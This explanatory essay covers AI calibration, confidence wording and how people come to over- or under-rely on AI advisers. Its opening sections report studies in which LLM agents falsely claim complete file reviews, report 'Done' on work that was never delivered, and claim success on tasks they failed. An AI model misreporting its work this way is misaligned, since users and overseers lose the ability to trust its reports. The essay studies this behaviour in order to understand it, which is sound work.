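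An agent can report which files it opened without estimating anything. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents report this accurately. They gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready to release. All the files fitted within each model's working memory. The researchers told each agent to report how it had scoped its review, and nothing encouraged it to cheat.

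The researchers then compared each report with the log. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, so an agent that skimmed every file passed. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its report or did not mention the files it had missed. The table gives the results for four of the models, with 100 runs each.

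| Model | Saw every file | Missed some and admitted it | Missed some and did not mention it | Missed some and claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| **Grok 4.6** | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Across all twelve models, 366 runs covered every file and 409 falsely claimed to have done so. Even if all 366 complete runs had reported full coverage, such a report would have been true only 47% of the time. Agents that made false claims missed the researchers' planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

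Smyth and colleagues do not try to establish why the agents misreport, and their definition does not require intent to deceive. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports into these categories. The five file-review jobs can't represent all agent work, but they include some, such as a security audit, where a skipped file could matter a great deal.

Developers now look for the same behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in the system cards (safety reports published with new models) for its Claude 5 models. Anthropic also acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents, or helper agents, without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. One possible cause is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.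 If a grader rewards work that looks finished, training can favour a confident report over an honest account of what is missing.

Other false reports come from checking too little. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The user still didn't have the work, because the agent had uploaded it to a different place from the one the requested change tracked, and the tests did not check delivery. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that study.

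Agents can also claim success on most of the tasks they fail. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents doing everyday tasks in simulated phone apps. Among the types of agent that announced when they had finished, 75.8% of failures included a claim of success. The rates were higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed success after exploring very little. People who judge AI by human standards would be least likely to check those tasks. Another language model reviewing the log can miss these failures because it can take the agent's confident language as evidence that it finished.

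### Whether the words match the confidence

Most users see words such as "probably" rather than percentages. Models use these words poorly by default, but a short instruction helps. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5-mini on hard factual questions and used human ratings to convert its wording into percentages. Telling the model to hedge if uncertain reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 48 points to 34 and raised separation from 76% to 81%.

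Other researchers asked whether particular phrases mean the same thing when a model uses them as they do to its readers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions from earlier psychological studies. They then fitted a value to each expression GPT-4o used in its answers, so that the values best predicted whether the answers were right. These are the results for a set of science questions.

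| Phrase | Meaning to people | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "sure" | 83% | 84% |
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "likely" | 66% | 0% |

From GPT-4o, "very likely" signalled a riskier answer than "I think", the opposite of what a reader would expect. The exact values deserve less weight, because the method pulls similarly worded phrases towards each other, several phrases received identical values, and 0% for "likely" can hardly hold in general. GPT-4o is also an old model. But the mismatch also appeared on school mathematics problems, where reading GPT-4o's phrases as people do separated right answers from wrong ones only 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Using the fitted values raised this to about 60%.

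If a model used each uncertainty phrase consistently, its users could learn how much confidence the phrase expressed. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the original. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence when it used that phrase on one set of questions, then checked whether the average held for other questions.

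For GPT-5, the average was off by 11 points on new questions from the same set and by 26 points on questions from a different set. A user who had worked out what "probably" means in GPT-5's answers about history would have to work it out again for medicine. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with gaps of 8 and 12 points.

Most models seemed to rank their phrases in much the same order from one set to another, partly because plain statements counted as a phrase. When Liu and Cohan left these out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With models like these, a user can learn something from whether an answer contains a hedge, but much less from which hedge it is.

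A developer can try to repair the wording after the model has answered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this in four steps.

1. Other language models read the answer several times and estimate how confident it sounds. This gives an average and a measure of how much the readings differ.
2. A formula corrects the average, using earlier answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong.
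3. The program looks up the corrected figure in a dictionary of hedges and picks those that readers would take to mean about the same.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with the chosen hedges.

If an answer sounds $\mu$ confident, the corrected figure in the second step is

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr)$$

where $\text{logit}(\mu) = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$, $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the earlier answers. Suppose the shop owner's assistant gives an answer about his home office that sounds 85% certain, and the fitted values are $w = 1$ and $b = -1.33$. The logit of 0.85 is 1.73. Subtracting 1.33 leaves 0.40, which corresponds to 60%. The program would then replace "You can deduct it" with something like "You can probably deduct it, but I'm not certain".

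The method improved calibration by up to 58% across three sets of questions and five families of models. The 58% came from questions similar to those used for fitting, and the researchers built the dictionary using language models in place of human readers. As long as $w$ is positive, the correction also leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. It can therefore remove general overconfidence, as in system B at the start of this section, but it can't identify which answers are wrong. That requires a better signal in the first step. Yeh and colleagues also allow the program to use the agreement between repeated answers or the model's internal probabilities, which Steyvers and colleagues found more informative than its prose.

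### What developers ask of their models

The leading developers say they want models to admit uncertainty. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge when it is uncertain or does not know, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also asks Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do while working.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, was released in May 2024 and ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking places no answer above a wrong answer, whereas the usual scoring treats them as equally bad. It also discourages needless hedging by placing a hedged right answer below a confident one. But it doesn't specify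 how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, so it doesn't determine whether a model should answer when it is 60% sure.

Stated norms are also poor evidence of behaviour. When Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it reported this 41% of the time, the highest share of the twelve models that Smyth and colleagues tested. In the other 59% of cases it reported a full review, contrary to Anthropic's document.

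### A guess, a disclaimer or a specific limit

Suppose the home-office deduction depends on whether the shop owner uses the room only for work. He hasn't said whether he does, and the assistant hasn't looked up this year's rules. It could reply in several ways.

| Reply | What he learns about the answer | What he can do next |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident guess:** "Yes, you can deduct it." | What the assistant's best guess is, but not that it is a guess | Claim the deduction, or check everything |
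| **Blanket disclaimer:** "I can make mistakes, so please consult a professional." | Nothing, because the same words could follow any answer | Pay an accountant, or ignore the warning |
| **Specific limit:** "It depends on whether you use the room only for work, and I haven't checked this year's rules." | Which two facts are missing | Supply one fact and look up the other |

The guess can still be useful. Using the earlier figures of $400 and $800, claiming the deduction on the assistant's word gains him $160 on average if the assistant is right about such questions 80% of the time. If it is right only half the time, claiming loses him $200 on average. He can't tell which is the case from "Yes, you can deduct it", because he would read the same sentence either way.

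The specific reply is more useful because it gives him a question he can answer, whether anyone else uses the room, instead of leaving him to judge how reliable the assistant is on tax, which he can't do. It also limits his doubt to the points that warrant it. He has no reason to distrust the assistant's explanation of how to fill in the form, or the bug it found in his checkout code. The assistant can still add its best guess, which may be all he wants if the stakes are low.

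However, a specific limit has to be true, and models sometimes misdescribe their own situation. Among the user complaints collected in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 3.1% of reported failures involved an agent misstating its tools or abilities, such as whether it could send an email, and 10.3% involved an agent misstating what it had done. An invented limit may be more convincing than a disclaimer because it sounds as if the system has examined the problem. The shop owner can easily confirm that he never mentioned how he uses the room, but he would find it harder to check a claim that the assistant had no access to this year's rules.

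An assistant that understates its ability also misleads him. If it replies "I can't help with tax" when it would have been right 80% of the time, he loses the $160 or pays an accountant for an answer he could have had for free. Since people carry beliefs from one task to another, he may also stop asking about invoices and payroll, and never learn what help he missed.

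## What experience, feedback and checking teach users

A shop owner who uses an AI assistant every day learns what it is good at largely through *ground-truth feedback*, information from outside the system that shows him whether an answer was right. If the assistant's fix to his checkout code fails, payments stop going through and he knows within the hour. Wrong advice about his home office produces no such signal, so he can use the assistant for both jobs for a year and gather evidence only about its coding.

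Occasional feedback teaches slowly. If a system gets a share $e$ of its answers wrong, and a user learns the truth about a random share $f$ of them, she will discover her first error after about

$$\frac{1}{e f}$$

answers. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, that means about 20 answers if she always learns the truth, and about 200 if she learns it one time in ten.

### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

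In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much feedback matters by giving people advisers of very different quality. Participants first answered 30 hard two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five questions with an adviser in a chat window. The adviser was a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth), and the researchers told it which answer to argue for.

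In the first four conversations, the AI adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table gives the share who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and fifth question | Adviser had been right every time | Right half the time | Never right |
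|---|---|---|---|
| First: feedback, a question they were unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second: no feedback, a question they were unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third: feedback, a right answer they were sure of | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third: no feedback, a right answer they were sure of | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Fourth: feedback, an answer they were sure of | 90% | 55% | not tested |

With feedback, people treated good and bad advisers differently. Without it, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly chose who got feedback, so differences between groups of participants are unlikely to explain the result.

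Every switch counted in the 67% was over-reliance, because in the third experiment's last conversation the adviser was always wrong, and participants had been right and about 95% sure of their answers. People who had received full feedback and whose adviser had been perfect until then gave up a right answer more often than people who had learned nothing about their adviser. Feedback taught them which adviser to trust, but it didn't help them notice when a trusted adviser made a mistake.

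They had good reason to switch, though. They had confidently answered two earlier questions wrong, and both times the adviser had disagreed and the feedback had shown that the adviser was right. Across the experiments, people who were at least 90% sure of an answer were wrong 45% of the time, so the feedback also corrected their overconfidence.

The 61% who followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four are harder to defend. Under the version of Bayes' rule that Biswas and colleagues used, someone with no firm prior opinion (a belief of 50%, worth two imagined trials) should now put the adviser's accuracy at 17% and do the opposite of what it recommends. But someone who starts out believing that the adviser is right 90% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, would lower her estimate only to 64% after four errors and still follow it. The result therefore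 fits the view that people grant AI authority in advance, although Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants were least sure of these questions.

Shaw and Nave's experiment could not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of paying participants for accuracy. Jones and colleagues gave feedback without paying for accuracy, and their results show that feedback alone can change how much people rely on an adviser. Payment might have made participants even more careful.

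The experiments exaggerate some features of ordinary use. In ordinary use, few assistants are wrong every time, and nobody has told them to defend a false answer. Each participant also had only five short conversations in one sitting, with feedback that was either immediate and authoritative or absent. Everyday feedback is often late, partial or open to dispute.

### How far people follow an adviser at the start

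Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it more than they build it. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time. After four rounds of perfect advice, the figure was 90%, which was not a significant rise. A fairer comparison, in which the AI was equally likely to be right at both points, gives a rise from 74% to 90%. Evidence of error had more effect. Over the first four conversations of the first experiment, the rate of switching fell from 77% to 54% when the AI was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% when it was never right.

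For some participants in the fourth experiment, the adviser was another participant. Across all conversations, including those where participant and adviser already agreed, participants' final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. The gap was already present in the first conversation, where people who disagreed with a human adviser switched only 50% of the time. A perfect record raised the share who followed a human adviser in the last conversation only from 45% to 51%, compared with 55% to 90% for the AI.

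The quality of the arguments could explain much of this apparent deference to machines. The human advisers were not experts, and the researchers had assigned them a side at random. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. The AI's messages were four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for people. The instructions did not specify whether the adviser was human. About half of the participants with a human adviser believed it was an AI, and they followed the advice about as often as those who recognised that their adviser was a person.

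In one version of the third experiment, participants saw no argument, only a line giving the "LLM Assistant's" answer. On their first disagreement with it, about 30% of those who saw this line and got feedback switched, compared with 61% to 74% of those who had a conversation. The label had some influence even on confident people, but a persuasive argument added much more, so prior belief in AI's authority can't by itself explain the high initial reliance.

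Participants without feedback noticed some errors. In the second experiment's first four conversations, they accepted 83% of the always-right adviser's corrections and 53% of the always-wrong adviser's. They also rated the always-wrong adviser as more often incorrect. But in the fifth conversation, they followed both advisers equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A user can reject several bad answers in this way without lowering her opinion of the system.

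Participants who learned that an adviser was unreliable still did not learn why. After seeing the always-wrong adviser fail four times, they thought it almost equally likely that it was making honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. It had in fact been told to mislead them. The difference matters for what to do next, because an honest adviser with poor knowledge of physics may still be useful on other subjects, while a deliberately misleading one is dangerous on all of them.

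### What experienced users of Claude Code do differently

Programmers get more feedback than most AI users because code either runs or fails, so they are a good group in which to look for learning from experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code on a user's computer.

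By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can have it approve everything automatically. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, in which newcomers approve every step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

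This interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't require anyone to have learned where to look. Suppose that users at every level of experience interrupt a share $a$ of turns in automatic sessions and a share $m$ in manual ones, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. The published rates then give

$$0.2a + 0.8m = 5\%, \qquad 0.4a + 0.6m = 9\%$$

The solution is $a = 21\%$ and $m = 1\%$. If all users had always interrupted at those rates, the wider use of automatic approval would produce the whole increase from 5% to 9%. In that case, experienced users would have learned that they could stop approving each step, but they might be no better at knowing when to intervene.

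Selection could also produce the pattern. People who reach 750 sessions found that Claude Code worked well enough to keep using, while someone who lost a day's work to it in her first week may have quit, so the experienced group would not include her or reflect what she learned. Anthropic also acknowledges that some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken time to find the setting, which is not on by default. And experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would raise the number of interruptions even if their judgment stayed the same.

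An interruption also doesn't reliably show that a user has caught a mistake. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists the reasons people gave for interrupting. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others already had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic reports that interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes or that people looked less closely. Finding out which would require checking the work that users let through.

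On complex tasks, the agent stops to ask for help more often than people interrupt it. It does so more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches, which accounts for 35% of stops, while 13% are to clarify a vague request. Many of these questions are about what the user wants, so they don't show that the agent recognises its own errors. In tests, other models found it easier to recognise a hard task than to predict whether a particular attempt would fail.

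Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of those on simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks. A long job can include far too many steps for a person to approve one at a time, but less oversight means that users rely more on the agent to report problems on the jobs where mistakes are hardest to spot.

Anthropic also sees signs of underreliance. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, without sudden jumps when new models came out. Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product all contributed. It also thinks models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a conclusion it has an interest in because it sells the agent. Its evidence includes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take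 a person nearly five hours, but many users would want a higher success rate before they stopped watching.

### Whether knowing about AI protects people

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) offers little support for the idea that a course on how AI works can make up for slow learning from direct experience. In the study, 246 Americans answered 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools, and had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. They then estimated how many they had got right, without having seen any results.

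On average, participants solved 12.98 problems and thought they had solved 16.50. They scored about three points higher than people in an earlier study who worked without AI, so the AI probably helped. But the breakdown of scores implies that nobody solved more than 16, so the average estimate was higher than the best result.

Before starting, the same people had expected to solve 15.96 problems with the AI's help, and thought the AI alone would solve 16.54. Their opinion of their own performance therefore barely changed after 20 problems, which took them an average of 42 minutes. They saw a fluent answer to each problem but had no sign of whether it was right.

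Participants also rated their own AI literacy in a questionnaire. Those who reported more technical knowledge and a more critical attitude were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. They may have overestimated how much their knowledge would help them catch the AI's errors. But someone who generally rates herself highly will claim both more knowledge and a better score, so the finding is better evidence that people who consider themselves knowledgeable still misjudge their performance than that learning about AI makes their judgment worse.

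Few participants tested the AI's answers. The published version of the study covered about 500 people in two experiments. Most rarely sent more than one message per problem, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account by the Finnish research institute HIIT. Many copied the question into the chat and accepted the reply, even though the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. This incentive gave them no new information for judging their performance.

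In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were slightly more accurate when answering alone, but the AI persuaded them just as easily. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, were about 4 percentage points less likely to switch answers. This effect is small, but it suggests that resisting a bad argument depends more on working through it than on knowing in general that AI makes mistakes.

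### How users describe learning the limits

In December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 2025). Of the 187 who used such systems, 82% already knew that language models can invent facts, and 68% had noticed it happen.

49% said this had not changed their trust, 20% said it had lowered it slightly and 31% said it had lowered it a great deal. Very few stopped using the system. These answers don't fit a general pattern of people abandoning AI after an error, but they don't show that people became better at spotting errors. Some participants lost trust only during the survey, when the researchers showed them an invented answer. One said she now felt unsure about every answer AI had ever given her.

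Many participants described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported only 70% or 80% trust when the answer had to be correct. ChatGPT doesn't become less accurate when an answer matters more, so this participant seems to use "trust" for a decision about whether to check. It makes good sense to check more when an error would do more harm, but a user can follow that rule without knowing where errors are likely, and so may still know very little about what the system can do.

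Another participant followed a fuller rule, checking more when an error would do more harm, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they knew too little to judge it. The last condition is important because other people checked less when they knew too little. Some who did not check said they thought ChatGPT was reputable, or that its information came from reliable websites. Like the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, they misunderstood where its answers came from.

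Several participants relied on a gut feeling that something was off. This can catch an implausible answer but not an error that sounds right, and users don't learn about the errors they miss. Suppose a system gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and a user notices three. If she assumes the rest are right, she will estimate its accuracy at 97% instead of 90%, and more use won't correct the estimate as long as she keeps noticing the same share of errors. The 18% of users who said they had never encountered an invented fact may have been lucky or failed to notice one.

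People's accounts of their own checking may also be inaccurate. In the survey, 38% said they always checked ChatGPT's information and 51% said they sometimes did. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI content. They also found people who claimed to check everything but accepted the system's summaries without question. In Cheng and colleagues' study of personal questions, most donors misjudged how they used AI until they saw their own logs.

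### A tournament with feedback after every question

People can learn a system's strengths much faster under favourable conditions. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents. The agents had nicknames such as "Magicarp", and players knew nothing about them at first. Writers had made the questions difficult for both people and AI.

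On some questions, any player or AI teammate could press a buzzer and answer at once. A wrong answer lost the team points and prevented anyone else on the team from answering, so players could mute an AI for the rest of the game. They therefore had to decide whether to let the AI answer before seeing what it would say. On other questions, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers, confidence figures and explanations from two AIs, and made a final choice.

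An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest influence on whether a team muted it. Teams also muted AIs more often on subjects where they did badly, such as music, and left them active on literature and military history. Muting earned eight of the nine teams more points than leaving the AIs active would have, and teams gained 79% of what perfect foresight would have gained them. Teams made 73% of muting decisions after the best moment, often when the AI had already lost them points. Another 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average, so some teams went without a useful AI for half the game.

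When teams changed their answer after seeing the AIs' suggestions, it was usually because the two AIs agreed (55% of cases) or because of their own knowledge (35%). They rarely relied on the AIs' explanations or confidence figures. They were right not to rely on the figures, which were almost useless for choosing between two AIs that disagreed. But an AI's agreement with a team could mislead it. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams missed the right answer 64.5% of the time.

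Even so, final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for teams alone and 59% for a randomly chosen AI. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have. They also improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed and the team did not know the answer, it picked the right AI 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end of the tournament. Chance may account for part of the rise, since the starting figure is below 50%, but blind deference would have kept teams near 50% throughout.

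Unlike Jones and colleagues' participants, these players learned to choose between answers as well as between advisers. They had advantages that most users lack. They were experts who cared about winning, they learned the correct answer within minutes, and they could compare several AIs on one question and discuss with each other which AIs were good. The tournament shows that people can learn a system's limits from use, but it had 23 players and used agents built on older models such as GPT-4.1, so it can't show how much typical users would learn.

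### Buttons that invite people to check

A designer can try to supply the missing feedback by building a check into the chatbot. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant, which gave each of them false information. Each person used either a more conversational or a less conversational version. The assistant also had either no check, a small warning icon, a button that users could press to see whether evidence supported the answer, or the same button, which they had to press before continuing.

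People believed the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar say this is because it weakened the usual assumption that machines are mechanical and can't grasp feelings or make subjective judgments. Some of the false claims were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy, which McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

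The warning icon had little effect, and the button reduced trust only among people who pressed it. Nearly half did so when checking was optional. Some of them may already have been suspicious, so comparing them with people who didn't check may overstate the effect of checking. The button also had an advantage over real tools, because the researchers knew the answer was false and could make the check reveal it. Since every answer was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and the experiment can't show whether people who check also keep their trust in true answers.

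### Making people think first

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are techniques that make users think before they see the AI's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested several, such as asking people to commit to their own decision before showing them the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this work, these techniques reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did when people made single decisions.

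Later results are mixed. In *AI Watchdog*, 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing devices failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In another study, people followed fewer wrong answers when they saw only part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and fewest when they saw the whole solution.

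The experiments by Jones and colleagues also suggest a limit to forcing, although they weren't designed to test it. Every participant committed to an answer and rated their confidence in it before any adviser appeared. Without feedback, about nine in ten still switched on questions they were unsure of, and more than four in ten gave up a right answer they were sure of. The quiz teams also committed first, but they rarely gave up a right answer. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so committing first may have helped in both. But it isn't enough when someone faces a fluent argument and can't find out who is right.

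Thinking first also requires some knowledge of the subject. The shop owner can form his own view of a bug before he asks the assistant, then test the fix with a trial order. He has no view of his own on the tax question about his home office, so a forced pause would only delay his accepting the answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A link to the exact tax rule would probably help the shop owner more than time to reflect, because he could compare one paragraph with what he knows about his own room.
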